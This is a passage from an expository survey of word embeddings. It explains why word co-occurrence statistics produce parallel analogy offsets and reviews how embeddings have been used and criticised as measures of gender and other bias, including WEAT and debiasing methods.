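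They add that analogy has never been a rule of inference. Earth supports life and Mars resembles it in several ways, but it doesn't follow that Mars supports life too. People decide case by case which similarities matter, so applying one operation to every question is unlikely to be enough, however good the vectors are, and this too is mainly a problem with the test.

Some of their points are valid criticisms of embeddings. A single vector for "queen" mixes the monarch with the rock band, which changes its offset from "king". Written text also omits much of what children learn from, including events too ordinary to write down. Better training data or a separate vector for each sense could reduce these faults.

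If people judge relations irregularly, irregular offsets might be realistic. Rogers and colleagues suggest this, though they say it remains to be seen how far the parallel holds. The offsets would have to be irregular in the same places as people's judgements, and the evidence for that is mixed. Offsets follow people's ratings for some relations and not at all for others, and with a symmetric measure such as cosine they can't reproduce the effect of order. The prefix "re-" is also a poor match. Rogers and colleagues would expect native speakers who notice the pattern to get every such verb right, with irregularity only in their response times, but GloVe usually missed "remarry".

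## Why word counts produce parallel offsets

The offsets between singular and plural words, such as "student" and "students", point in somewhat similar directions, although word2vec isn't trained to produce this pattern. Any regularity in the offsets must therefore come from the text, through how often words occur near each other. There are several theories of how this happens.

### From counts to dot products

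PMI compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance, and it is easy to compute from counts. Suppose a program collects 10,000 pairs of a word and a neighbour. "King" is the word in 100 of them, and "throne" is the neighbour in 50. By chance, the two would occur together 100 × 50 / 10,000 = 0.5 times. If they occur together 4 times, that is eight times as often as expected by chance, so their PMI is log 8, or 2.08 with natural logarithms. A pair that occurs half as often as expected by chance has a PMI of −0.69, and a pair that never occurs has a PMI of minus infinity.

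Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out which dot product skip-gram with negative sampling aims for. Let x be the dot product of word w's vector and neighbour c's vector. Write #(w, c) for the number of times the pair occurs, #(w) and #(c) for the counts of each word, and N for the number of pairs in total. If the program draws k random words for each true neighbour, the part of the training objective that depends on x is

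#(w, c) log σ(x) + k × [#(w) #(c) / N] × log σ(−x)

The first term rises with x and the second falls. Their sum is highest where its slope is zero, which is at

x = PMI(w, c) − log k

With k = 5, for example, "king" and "throne" appear 4 times as a true pair and on average 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 times as a false one. The best probability for the program to give them is therefore 4/6.5, or 0.615. σ(x) equals 0.615 when x = 0.47, which is log 8 − log 5.

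One can picture these targets as a huge table with a row for every word, a column for every neighbour, and the PMI minus log k in each cell. Training adjusts two much narrower tables, one of word vectors and one of neighbour vectors, to make their dot products reproduce the values in the huge one. This is called matrix factorisation, and Levy and Goldberg call it implicit because the program never builds the huge table.

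Their derivation assumes that every dot product can take its best value independently of the others, which would require vectors far longer than the usual few hundred numbers. In their trials with k = 5, the trained objective was 39.3% away from its optimum at 100 numbers per word, and 7.13% away at 1,000. They also assumed that the program draws random words in proportion to their frequency, whereas word2vec first raises the frequency to the power of 3/4, though they say the formula is easy to adapt. When the vectors are too short to fit every cell, training prioritizes frequent pairs. The derivation therefore shows which table word2vec compresses, but not which compressed version training produces.

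### The ratio condition

PMI(w, c) can also be written as log [P(c | w) / P(c)], where P(c | w) is the proportion of w's neighbours that are c. Subtracting the row for "man" from the row for "king" cancels both P(c) and log k, and leaves log [P(c | king) / P(c | man)] in each column. The offset from "man" to "king" therefore equals the offset from "woman" to "queen" in the PMI table exactly when

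P(c | king) / P(c | man) = P(c | queen) / P(c | woman)

for every context word c. Here are some invented counts per 100,000 neighbours:

| Context word | man | king | woman | queen | king / man | queen / woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| throne | 10 | 400 | 5 | 200 | 40 | 40 |
| she | 200 | 100 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| guitar | 20 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 0.5 | 5 |

"She" is ten times as common near the female words as near the male ones, but it still meets the condition because, for both sexes, it is half as common near the royal word as near the non-royal one. "Guitar" breaks the condition because Queen is also a rock band.

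If the condition holds in the table and the learned dot products match the table exactly, the vector king − man − queen + woman has a dot product of zero with every neighbour vector. When the neighbour vectors together span the whole space, only the zero vector has this property, so the offsets king − man and queen − woman must be equal.

This turns a question about vectors into one about text, but it doesn't explain why the ratios should match. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, add that it leaves open how closely the ratios match in practice, how many dimensions the vectors need, and whether a program learns some analogies before others.

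### Three explanations and their assumptions

Arora, Li and colleagues, in *A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings* (2015), addressed the related question of why vectors of about 300 numbers can reproduce the PMI table for a whole dictionary fairly closely, which no theory had explained. They proposed that every word has a true position in a space of meanings and that a writer produces text by wandering through this space, so words near each other in it also occur together. If the words are spread evenly in all directions, the dot product of two vectors approximately equals their PMI, and small departures from the ratio condition do little harm to analogies.

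The weak point is the assumption that words are spread evenly, which can be checked with eigenvectors. An eigenvector of a symmetric table gives each word a number, describing a pattern across the vocabulary. Its eigenvalue is the strength of that pattern, and adding up all the patterns, weighted by strength, rebuilds the table. If the words were spread evenly, the main patterns would all be equally strong. Korchinski and colleagues point out that in real text their strengths vary widely. They also object that the strongest patterns already correspond to meaningful distinctions, which seems unlikely in a space that looks the same in every direction.

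Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018), looked for conditions on how often the four words in an analogy occur with one another. Their theory links these co-occurrences to distances between the word vectors, and so to the side lengths of the figure that the four words form. If opposite sides are equally long and all four words lie in one plane, the figure is a parallelogram, unless two of its sides cross. But four points in a space of hundreds of dimensions don't normally lie in one plane, and requiring them to do so assumes much of what the theory is meant to explain. Fournier and Dunbar think this requirement is unlikely to be met, given how weakly parallel real offsets are. The proof also requires vectors that reproduce the co-occurrence table exactly.

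Allen and Hospedales, in *Analogies Explained* (2019), built their explanation on paraphrases. "King" is roughly a paraphrase of "man" and "royal" together, because it occurs in the surroundings one would expect where both of those words are present. In the same sense, they argue, man : king :: woman : queen holds because "king" and "woman" together paraphrase "man" and "queen" together. For two words w₁ and w₂ that occur together,

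log [P(c | w₁, w₂) / P(c)] = PMI(w₁, c) + PMI(w₂, c) + dependence terms

where the dependence terms measure how far the two words influence each other's presence. If the two pairs are perfect paraphrases, the left-hand side is the same for both. The PMI rows of "king" and "woman" then add up to those of "man" and "queen", apart from the dependence terms. Carrying this over to word vectors takes a further assumption, that the vectors are close to a linear transformation of the PMI rows.

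### Testing the paraphrase explanation

Fournier and Dunbar tested this account on a Wikipedia sample of 100 million characters, using word2vec vectors of 500 numbers and a window of five words. They first tested how well a linear transformation of the PMI rows predicted the word2vec vectors. For the 10,000 most common words, the predicted and learned vectors had an average correlation of 0.643. The correlation for "king" was unusually high, at 0.825. They were willing to accept the relationship as linear enough.

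The paraphrases were a bigger problem. Comparing the words around the pair "king" and "woman" with those around the pair "man" and "queen" requires text in which the words of each pair occur together. Only 16% of the pairs needed for the BATS questions ever occurred within the same window. Allen and Hospedales had foreseen this and restricted their theory to windows wide enough to avoid it. But Fournier and Dunbar's vectors came from the same narrow window and still performed about as well as expected on analogies.

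For pairs that did occur, Fournier and Dunbar measured how much the surroundings of the two supposed paraphrases differed. They then ranked the correct paraphrase against all 100 million pairs formed from the 10,000 most common words. If paraphrase explained success, the correct pair would rank near the top. Its average rank was between about 727,000 and 52 million, depending on the relation, so a pair such as "king" and "woman" typically had a great many better paraphrases than "man" and "queen".

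The size of the error doesn't predict success either. It averages about 132 for the eight inflectional relations in their results and 114 for the five derivational ones, although word2vec is far better at inflections.

Some of this error may come from too little data. A word pair that occurs only once or twice gives a very poor estimate of the words that typically surround it, and Fournier and Dunbar had to replace infinite values with large finite ones. A much bigger collection of text might improve the ranks, but it would have to improve them by a factor of about a million, and the vectors work without the extra text. The ratio condition is easier to meet with limited text because "king" and "woman" each only have to occur with ordinary context words such as "throne" and "she", not with each other.

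### Words as bundles of attributes

Korchinski and colleagues explain where the matching ratios could come from. They treat each word as a list of d attributes with two possible values, such as royal or not royal, feminine or masculine, noun or adjective. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers have long described concepts by lists of features. They then assume that each attribute affects a word's company independently of the others. In the simplest version, where both values of each attribute are equally common, the ratio of observed to expected co-occurrence for words i and j is

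M(i, j) = product over all attributes k of (1 + s_k if i and j agree on k, 1 − s_k if they differ)

where s_k, between 0 and 1, is the strength of attribute k. The ratio condition follows at once. "King" and "man" differ only in royalty, as do "queen" and "woman", so moving from one to the other changes the frequency of any context word by a factor that depends only on whether that context word is royal.

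The smallest example has two attributes and four words. Let royalty have strength 0.25 and gender 0.16. "Man" and "woman" agree on royalty and differ in gender, so their ratio is 1.25 × 0.84 = 1.05. The full table is:

| | man | woman | king | queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 1.45 | 1.05 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| woman | 1.05 | 1.45 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| king | 0.87 | 0.63 | 1.45 | 1.05 |
| queen | 0.63 | 0.87 | 1.05 | 1.45 |

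It has four eigenvectors, here with +1 or −1 for each word:

| Pattern | man | woman | king | queen | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| constant | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 4 |
| royalty | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 1 |
| gender | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0.64 |
| royalty × gender | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0.16 |

For the royalty pattern, the first row of the table gives −1.45 − 1.05 + 0.87 + 0.63 = −1, which is the eigenvalue 1 times the pattern's entry for "man".

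The best vectors with K numbers per word use the K strongest patterns, each scaled to length 1 and then multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. This gives coordinates of 1 for the constant pattern, ±0.5 for royalty, ±0.4 for gender and ±0.2 for the product. With two coordinates, "king" and "queen" are both (1, 0.5), so the vectors separate royals from commoners but not men from women. With three, "man" is (1, −0.5, −0.4), "woman" is (1, −0.5, 0.4), "king" is (1, 0.5, −0.4) and "queen" is (1, 0.5, 0.4). Then king − man + woman gives (1, 0.5, 0.4), the vector for "queen".

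Adding a fourth coordinate makes the analogy less accurate. The coordinate is 0.2 for "man" and "queen" and −0.2 for "woman" and "king", so "king" − "man" + "woman" gives −0.6, while "queen" has 0.2. The result is now 0.8 away from "queen" and 0.89 away from "king", so "queen" is still closer, but only slightly.

Taking logarithms removes this fault. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so each attribute adds its contribution to the PMI table separately, and no pattern for royalty times gender remains. Analogies then hold exactly, no matter how many coordinates one keeps.

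With more attributes, each pattern in the table of ratios corresponds to a set of attributes, and its eigenvalue is 2^d times the product of their strengths. All strengths are below 1, so a single attribute always has a larger eigenvalue than any combination that includes it. The leading eigenvectors therefore tend to correspond to single attributes. If strengths are uneven, though, a combination can rank above a single attribute outside it. For example, two attributes with strengths of 0.9 and 0.8 have a product of 0.72, so their combined pattern ranks well above a third attribute with a strength of 0.1.

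### Four observations about analogies

Korchinski and colleagues designed the model to account for four findings about real embeddings, and the example illustrates three of them. The strongest eigenvectors separate aspects of meaning because each one tends to carry an attribute. Analogy accuracy improves and then levels off as the vectors gain dimensions, because each added coordinate can separate one more attribute until none are left. Logarithms of the ratios work better than the raw ratios because taking the logarithm removes the combined patterns. In a test with Wikipedia text and 10,000 words, accuracy with the logarithms levelled off at high dimensions and was higher throughout than with the raw ratios.

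More surprisingly, in 2020 Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos removed from their training text every sentence containing both words of a related pair, such as "king" and "queen", and the analogies still worked. This suggests that a program can learn how two words relate without seeing them in the same sentence.

In the model, sentences that contain both "king" and "queen" hardly matter. Eight attributes give 2⁸ = 256 words and a table of 65,536 cells, of which only 256 belong to pairs that differ in gender alone. Erasing those cells changes the table by an amount on the order of √256 = 16, while the eigenvalues for the attributes are on the order of 256, so the leading patterns barely change. The gender coordinate of "queen" comes from its co-occurrence with all the other gendered words in the vocabulary, and "king" contributes only a tiny part. Korchinski and colleagues repeated the deletion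 on the Wikipedia table, one relation at a time, and lost little accuracy, although at high dimensions the deletion added noise that eventually broke the analogies.

The model also holds under more realistic conditions. A real language has no word for most combinations of attributes, so one test with 12 attributes kept only a random 15% of the 4,096 possible words. It also added noise to the counts. Analogies still worked very well once the vectors had at least 12 coordinates. With noise, very long vectors did worse again because their later coordinates contained little but noise.

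This explanation depends mostly on the assumption of independence, which is a strong one. Korchinski and colleagues acknowledge that words with several senses, such as "bank", complicate the counts, and that some attributes depend on others in a hierarchy. Without noise, the model also predicts exact parallelograms, but the average cosine between word2vec's inflectional offsets is only about 0.3. Noise could account for the gap. If each offset is a part shared across the relation plus a random part specific to the word pair, the average cosine is roughly the shared part's fraction of the squared length, which would be about 30% for inflectional offsets.

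### The order in which word2vec learns

Levy and Goldberg's result left open which compressed table word2vec arrives at. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, answered this for a close approximation. They replaced word2vec's objective with a simpler one that nearly matches it while the dot products are small, an approach that *The Spectral Underpinning of word2vec* (2020) had also taken. They gave each word one vector instead of two, and chose weights that stop very frequent words from dominating. Training then amounts to an ordinary least-squares fit to a table whose cells are

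M* = 2(r − 1) / (r + 1)

where r is the ratio of observed to expected co-occurrence. For r = 1.2 this gives 0.18, the same as PMI to two decimal places. For a pair that never occurs it gives −2, where PMI gives minus infinity. The difference turns out to be important, as their results with 200 numbers per word and two billion words of Wikipedia show:

| Vectors | Google analogies solved (%) | Correlation with human similarity rankings |
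|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0 | 0.744 |
| trained on the simpler objective | 65.1 | 0.755 |
| direct factorisation of M* | 66.3 | 0.755 |
| direct factorisation of PMI, negatives set to 0 | 50.6 | 0.740 |
| direct factorisation of PMI | 8.4 | 0.448 |

A least-squares fit to plain PMI uses most of its capacity on the huge negative values of word pairs that rarely occur together. So the claim that word2vec factorises the PMI matrix is true of its ideal target, but compressing that matrix by least squares, the most obvious method, gives vectors that can hardly solve analogies.

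The simpler objective can also be solved for every moment of training. If the vectors start very small and random, they spread out along one eigenvector of M* at a time, strongest first. An eigenvector with eigenvalue λ appears after a time of about (1/λ) log(λ/v), where v is the small initial variance along it. For v = 0.0001, an eigenvalue of 10 takes 1.15 units of time and an eigenvalue of 1 takes 9.2, so the weaker one appears long after the stronger one is complete. Stopping training early therefore has the same effect as using vectors with fewer dimensions.

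In Wikipedia text, the first three directions correspond to broad topics. The first seems to be biography, since its nearest words are names such as "jones", "scott" and "frank", and the next two are government and geography. By about the hundredth direction, the nearest words no longer suggest any topic. No single direction corresponds to a relation from the analogy test. The offsets between verb forms such as "went" and "going" lie mostly along a few of the leading directions, many of them related to history or change over time.

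Karkada and colleagues compared the common part of a relation's offsets with the random variation around it. As training adds directions, the common part grows first, and later directions add mostly noise. Relations whose common part reached a higher peak relative to the variation also scored higher on analogies. Accuracy often stayed high even as noise built up, because the extra directions also moved competing words further away. "Tokyo" can remain the nearest word to Japan + Paris − France even as the result of the arithmetic moves further from it. This is another reason accuracy is a poor measure of how parallel the offsets are.

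Their own measure also has a weakness. The common part is almost entirely the average offset, which doesn't depend on how the words are paired. A strong signal is therefore not by itself evidence that the program has matched each country to its capital.

The neat sequence depends on the choice of weights, and in real word2vec the directions mix slightly as they grow. Karkada and colleagues argue that the sequence also holds from a random start, but they don't fully prove it. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025), a related analysis of next-word prediction, also finds that concepts emerge as the main components of the training statistics. In a simplified version of that model, the program learned all the components at once under one way of weighting the errors, so the text alone doesn't determine the order.

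### Circles and trees

Some attributes have more than two values and a natural order. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, studied months, years and places. In Wikipedia, how often two months occur together depends mainly on the time between them, so January and March occur together about as often as June and August. A table of these counts has waves as its eigenvectors. The two strongest are a cosine and a sine with a period of one year, and together they place the months on a circle. Years form an open curve because, unlike months, they don't repeat.

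The order of the months is robust in the same way as analogies. When Karkada and colleagues erased all co-occurrences between months, vectors of 1,000 numbers still put the months in the right order around a circle. (They left out "May" because it has other meanings.) Seasonal words supply the missing information, since "ski" occurs more with "December" and "beach" with "August". A few strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not help.

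Neither this work nor the model of binary attributes covers categories within categories, such as dogs within mammals within animals. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) addresses these using WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a tree. On average, co-occurrence falls quickly towards zero as two words get further apart in the tree. From this, the theory derives a hierarchical geometry in which longer vectors add finer distinctions, but it leaves out how real pairs scatter around the average. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the symmetry argument to a wider family of symmetries and computes its embeddings from the eigenvectors of the same M* table.

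### Relations that should fail

In the attribute model, two pairs of words share an offset only if the words in each pair differ in the same attributes. Synonyms such as "sofa" and "couch" differ in none, so the offset between them should be noise. Word2vec's average cosine of 0.03 for thesaurus-like relations, which include synonyms, fits this well. Opposites should also lack a common offset, because different pairs can differ in different attributes. "Hot" and "cold" differ in temperature, and "rich" and "poor" in wealth, so their offsets should be perpendicular. Offsets should line up only among opposites of the same kind, which is roughly what Makrai and colleagues found when they sorted antonyms into classes.

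The prefix "re-" violates the ratio condition because it changes the subject differently in "union" and "reunion" than in "entry" and "reentry", so no single factor for each context word can describe both pairs. A relation can also fail to produce parallel offsets because its attribute is weak, and its pattern is then learned late in training or lost in noise. Longer vectors or more text might help with a weak attribute, but not with "re-", because its ratios would still differ between pairs.

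A relation can be perfectly regular and still have no common offset, as with the months of the year. Going from each month to the next leads back to January after twelve steps, so the twelve offsets must add up to zero. If they are equally long, the average cosine between two different offsets is −1/11. If the months are evenly spaced on a circle, the offset from January to February points the opposite way from the offset from July to August. The relation would fail an analogy test, although a rotation by 30 degrees describes it exactly.

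Most of these predictions are explanations after the fact, since nobody has an independent list of the attributes of English words or their strengths. The ratios would be easier to check, because they can be calculated from word counts in any large text without training vectors. Korchinski and colleagues and Karkada and colleagues instead judged their accounts of analogies mainly by accuracy and did not compare correct pairs with shuffled ones. Their theories therefore remain largely untested on encyclopedic relations, where the results of these two measures differ most.

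## Embeddings as measurements of bias and meaning

Most analogy questions have an agreed answer, such as Paris for the capital of France. From about 2016, researchers also used embeddings to measure things that have no agreed answer, such as how strongly news articles associate certain occupations with women. They treated the results as evidence about the text, or about the society that produced it. Without known answers to check against, they could easily mistake a fault in the method for a discovery about society.

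### Generating analogies from "she" and "he"

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied the word2vec vectors from Google News. They gave a program just two words, "she" and "he", and had it look for other pairs x and y with a similar offset. The program scored each pair by

cos(she − he, x − y) if x and y are at most 1 apart, and 0 otherwise

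For vectors of length 1, a distance of 1 means a cosine of 0.5, so x and y had to be fairly similar words. Without this distance limit, the formula has the same weakness as PairDirection, and "her" was the best-scoring female partner for the vast majority of words.

The search covered 26,377 common lower-case words and phrases. Ten American crowd workers rated each of the 150 best pairs. At least five of the ten judged 72 pairs gender-appropriate, such as queen–king and convent–monastery. At least five saw a gender stereotype in 29 pairs, including nurse–surgeon, sewing–carpentry and cupcakes–pizzas.

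This search could not pair a word with itself, because the offset from a word to itself is zero and has no direction. The list could include nurse–surgeon but never surgeon–surgeon, so even a perfectly neutral embedding would have produced 150 pairs of different words. That makes it hard to judge whether a given number of stereotyped pairs is high.

Some of the other evidence in the paper avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on which answers a search allows. Bolukbasi and colleagues measured how far each occupation lies along the direction from "he" to "she". "Maestro", "skipper" and "protege" were at the "he" end, and "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were at the "she" end. These positions correlated at 0.51 with the crowd's ratings of how stereotyped the occupations are, and at 0.81 with the occupations' positions in a GloVe embedding of web text.

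### What the famous questions return

The analogy in the paper's title came from a different procedure. As Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2020), in *Fair Is Better than Sensational*, point out, "computer programmer" ranks 57,255th by frequency in the Google News vectors, and the search for pairs considered only the 50,000 most frequent entries. "Homemaker" is the answer from 3CosAdd, which normally forbids the question words. Nissim and colleagues ran the best-known questions again and allowed them:

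| Question | Question words forbidden | Question words allowed |
|---|---|---|
| man : doctor :: woman : ? | gynecologist | doctor |
| he : doctor :: she : ? | nurse | doctor |
| man : computer programmer :: woman : ? | homemaker | computer programmer |

3CosMul gives the same answers. An unbiased embedding should arguably return "doctor", but the usual program can't return it. Nissim and colleagues consider it unfair to call an embedding biased for not giving an answer that the code excludes.

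This is a good objection to using the analogies as evidence of bias, but the right-hand column doesn't show that the embedding is neutral. When 3CosAdd may return any word, it usually returns b. For example, it completes man : king :: woman : ? with "king". It would probably complete man : doctor :: woman : ? with "doctor" even if the embedding were strongly biased.

The wording of a question also affects the result. "Man is to doctor as woman is to nurse" is a standard illustration of bias, but the program returns "nurse" only when the question uses "he" and "she". With "man" and "woman", it returns "gynecologist". Researchers usually start from the man's occupation, but starting from the woman's is a different question with its own answer. It is also often unclear what an unbiased answer would be. For he : actor :: she : ? it is presumably "actress", but "doctor" has no such feminine form.

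The pair-scoring formula leaves fewer choices to the person asking, but its answers also depend on its settings. Nissim and colleagues used it to complete man : doctor :: woman : ? with different vocabularies and distance limits. A vocabulary of 10,000 words with a limit of 0.8 gave "doctors". The original settings gave "midwife", and a vocabulary of 100,000 words gave "gynecologist" at all five limits between 0.8 and 1.2. Since the question has no correct answer, nobody can check which settings are best.

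Researchers also choose which answers to publish. Nissim and colleagues examined three versions of a 2019 paper by Manzini and colleagues on racial and religious bias. In the first version, Manzini and colleagues accidentally swapped two words in their queries and reported black : criminal :: Caucasian : police, when they had actually found Caucasian : criminal :: black : police. They corrected this in the second version. Nissim and colleagues tried to reproduce its six examples with 3CosAdd, and in five of them a question word ranked above the published answer. For one example in the third version, the published answer ranked 7,172nd on average. The papers don't make clear which rule produced the answers, so a different rule may account for part of the mismatch. Nissim and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports the tenth answer also print the nine above it.

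They state plainly that embeddings contain human biases and that these need attention. But they argue that analogies are a poor tool for finding these biases, and that using them may have exaggerated some and hidden others.

### An association test without analogies

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) adapts the Implicit Association Test from psychology to word embeddings. In the original test, people sort words into paired categories as fast as they can. They tend to be faster when flowers share a category with pleasant words than when insects do, and psychologists treat the difference in time as a measure of association. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) replaces response times with cosine similarities between word vectors.

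The test needs two lists of target words, X and Y, such as names of flowers and insects, and two lists of attribute words, A and B, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. The association of one word w with the attributes is

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

The effect size compares the two lists of targets:

effect size = [mean of s over X − mean of s over Y] / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

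To see whether a difference could be due to chance, the program redistributes the target words between X and Y in every possible way and counts how often the difference is larger. With eight words in each list, there are 12,870 ways.

Caliskan and colleagues used GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words of web text, and took nearly all their word lists from earlier studies of people. Five of their ten results are:

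| Targets | Attributes | Effect size in people | Effect size in GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| flowers, insects | pleasant, unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| European American, African American names | pleasant, unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| male, female names | career, family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| mathematics, arts | male, female | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| science, arts | male, female | 1.47 | 1.24 |

"Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases" found every association it tested. The paper cautions against comparing the sizes in the two columns, because the subjects in the embedding test are words, not people. A related measure, which scores one word at a time, correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in 50 American occupations. This suggests that the geometry reflects something real outside the text. But the correlation can't separate stereotype from fact, since text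 that accurately recorded who does which job would presumably produce a similar one.

WEAT does not search the vocabulary, so it does not exclude any words as answers. Using published word lists also left less room to choose words that give a striking result.

### Frequency and other faults of the test

Later work nevertheless found faults in WEAT. Training fits the dot products between vectors, but the test uses cosines, which divide those dot products by the vectors' lengths. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) shows that this can make a neutral word look biased. Suppose a word of length 1 has a dot product of 2 with both a male and a female word, whose lengths are 4 and 5. Its cosines are then 0.5 and 0.4, so the test reports a male association. Vectors of frequent words tend to be longer or shorter than those of rare ones, depending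 on the embedding, so the cosines match only if the two attribute words are about equally common. Ethayarajh and colleagues assume that the vectors fit the word counts perfectly. They expect little trouble with pairs such as "man" and "woman", but more with looser lists such as pleasant and unpleasant words.

They also point out that the effect size does not measure the size of the underlying differences. If every list contains one word, the effect size is always 2 or −2, its most extreme values. They use this to show that "door" scores as more male than "curtain" when the attributes are "masculine" and "feminine", and as more female when they are "woman" and "man". The first result comes from a difference of 0.021 between cosines. Their table gives both results a p-value of 0, but two target words allow only two arrangements, so the p-value is meaningless as a significance test. Lists of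 eight or 25 words are much harder to rig, so the example is best taken as a warning about very short lists.

The test can also miss associations. It compares the two target lists with each other, so the effect size is zero when both are equally biased in the same direction. *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (2021) gives the example of "secretary" and "engineer" having the same relative similarity to "he" and "she". Researchers can test only for biases they think of, so *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) generates the tests automatically, partly because an American expert might not think to check Indian surnames for caste bias.

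In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) found a more serious problem in the single-word score s(w, A, B). They trained word2vec and GloVe on Wikipedia with all its words shuffled. In such text no word has any real association with men or women, but frequent words still scored as male. The effect was large for words that occur about 10,000 times or more, and with GloVe rare words scored as female. They think this happens because "he" occurs 11.8 million times in Wikipedia and "she" only 3.5 million, and embeddings encode frequency as well as meaning.

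The score for a single common word may therefore be partly or wholly an artefact of its frequency. WEAT subtracts one target list's scores from the other's, so the effect of frequency should largely cancel if the two lists contain equally common words, but few studies that compare arbitrary words can rely on this cancellation.

Valentini and colleagues prefer a measure that needs no vectors, the logarithm of P(x | A) / P(x | B), where P(x | A) is how often word x appears near the words in list A. In the shuffled text, it stayed roughly constant across frequencies, with a slight lean towards male. However, it counts only direct co-occurrences, which can mislead. Bolukbasi and colleagues warned in 2016 that a simple count would make nursing look male, because people tend to mention what is unexpected and "male nurse" is therefore several times as frequent as "female nurse". Longer lists that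 include "she" and "her" should reduce the problem.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the measurement. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022) distinguishes estimating the biases in a body of text from measuring those of a language system. Caliskan and colleagues designed WEAT to show that text carries human associations. Others then used it to predict how biased a system built on the embedding would be, an inference that *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) calls "a somewhat muddy logical journey". That paper found no correlation between geometric scores and bias in applications.

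### Removing the gender direction

If gender bias lies along one direction, it should be possible to delete it. Bolukbasi and colleagues took the offsets of ten pairs such as she–he and daughter–son and used principal component analysis to find the direction g that they mostly share. These offsets were not parallel, but g accounted for most of their variation. For each word that should be neutral, they removed the part of the vector along g and scaled the rest back to length 1:

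new w = (w − (w · g) g) / length of (w − (w · g) g)

The debiasing method in "Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?" preserved gender in words such as "mother" and "king", and placed the two words of each gendered pair, such as "mother" and "father", at equal distances from every neutral word. The share of stereotyped analogies among the top 150 then fell from 19% to 6%. The completion of "He is to doctor as she is to ..." changed from "nurse" to "physician". Accuracy on the MSR analogy questions stayed at 57.0%.

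Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that after debiasing, most of the bias could still be recovered from each word's nearest neighbors in the vector space. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". They selected the 500 most male and 500 most female words according to the original vectors, excluding words that are gendered by definition. They then clustered the debiased vectors of these words into two groups without using gender labels. The groups matched the original bias for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before debiasing.

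Gonen and Goldberg then measured a word's bias by how many of its nearest neighbours had originally leaned male. Across the vocabulary, this count correlated with the word's original position along the gender direction at 0.686 when the neighbours came from the debiased space, and at 0.741 when they came from the original space. A classifier trained on 1,000 strongly biased words predicted the original lean of 4,000 others with 88.88% accuracy after debiasing, down from 98.25% before. The results were similar for a version of GloVe whose training pushes gender into a single coordinate.

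The small size of the change explains much of this. Across 327 occupations, Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average absolute cosine of 0.08 with the gender direction. Deleting that direction from a word with this cosine leaves a vector whose cosine with the original is √(1 − 0.08²), or 0.997, so the distances between neutral words can hardly change.

Some of what is left over may not be bias. The strongest male words in Gonen and Goldberg's sample include "rookie", "training camp" and "journeyman", and the strongest female ones include "mums", "bra" and "breastfeeding". A program could sort many of these words by subject, with sport on one side and clothing and motherhood on the other. Bolukbasi and colleagues had already noted that "mathematician" and "geometry" both lean male but are similar for good reasons. Removing every trace of gender would also remove some ordinary subject matter.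 The finding still holds for practical purposes. Gonen and Goldberg give the example of a CV-screening program, which could learn to favour men from such neighbouring words without using the gender direction.

Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that, for vectors that fit the word counts perfectly, deleting the offsets of certain word pairs is equivalent to training on text that is neutral with respect to those pairs. The guarantee doesn't extend to other pairs. A word made neutral between "man" and "woman" may still be more strongly associated with "policeman" than with "policewoman", because the two pairs can have different offsets. *Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection* (2021) compared four methods, including one that repeatedly finds and removes a direction that a linear classifier can use to predict gender. All four removed the explicit associations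 with gender. Repeated deletion reduced the implicit ones the most, but a significant association remained.

### Neighbours that change between training runs

Gonen and Goldberg's measure relies on nearest neighbours, and so do many historians and social scientists who read a word's neighbour list as a summary of how a community uses the word. A list from a single embedding is less reliable than it looks. Training starts from random numbers and samples random negative examples, so two runs on the same text give different vectors. If the two spaces differed only by a rotation, each word would keep the same neighbours, but the neighbours change too.

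Laura Wendlandt, Jonathan Kummerfeld and Rada Mihalcea measured the stability of word embeddings in *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings* (2018). They defined a word's stability as the overlap between its ten nearest neighbours in two embeddings, so a word that keeps four of the ten is 40% stable. Even words that occurred 100 to 200 times in the training text were often unstable. GloVe was the most stable of the methods they compared, and nearest neighbours overlapped more when the embeddings were trained on texts from the same subject area.

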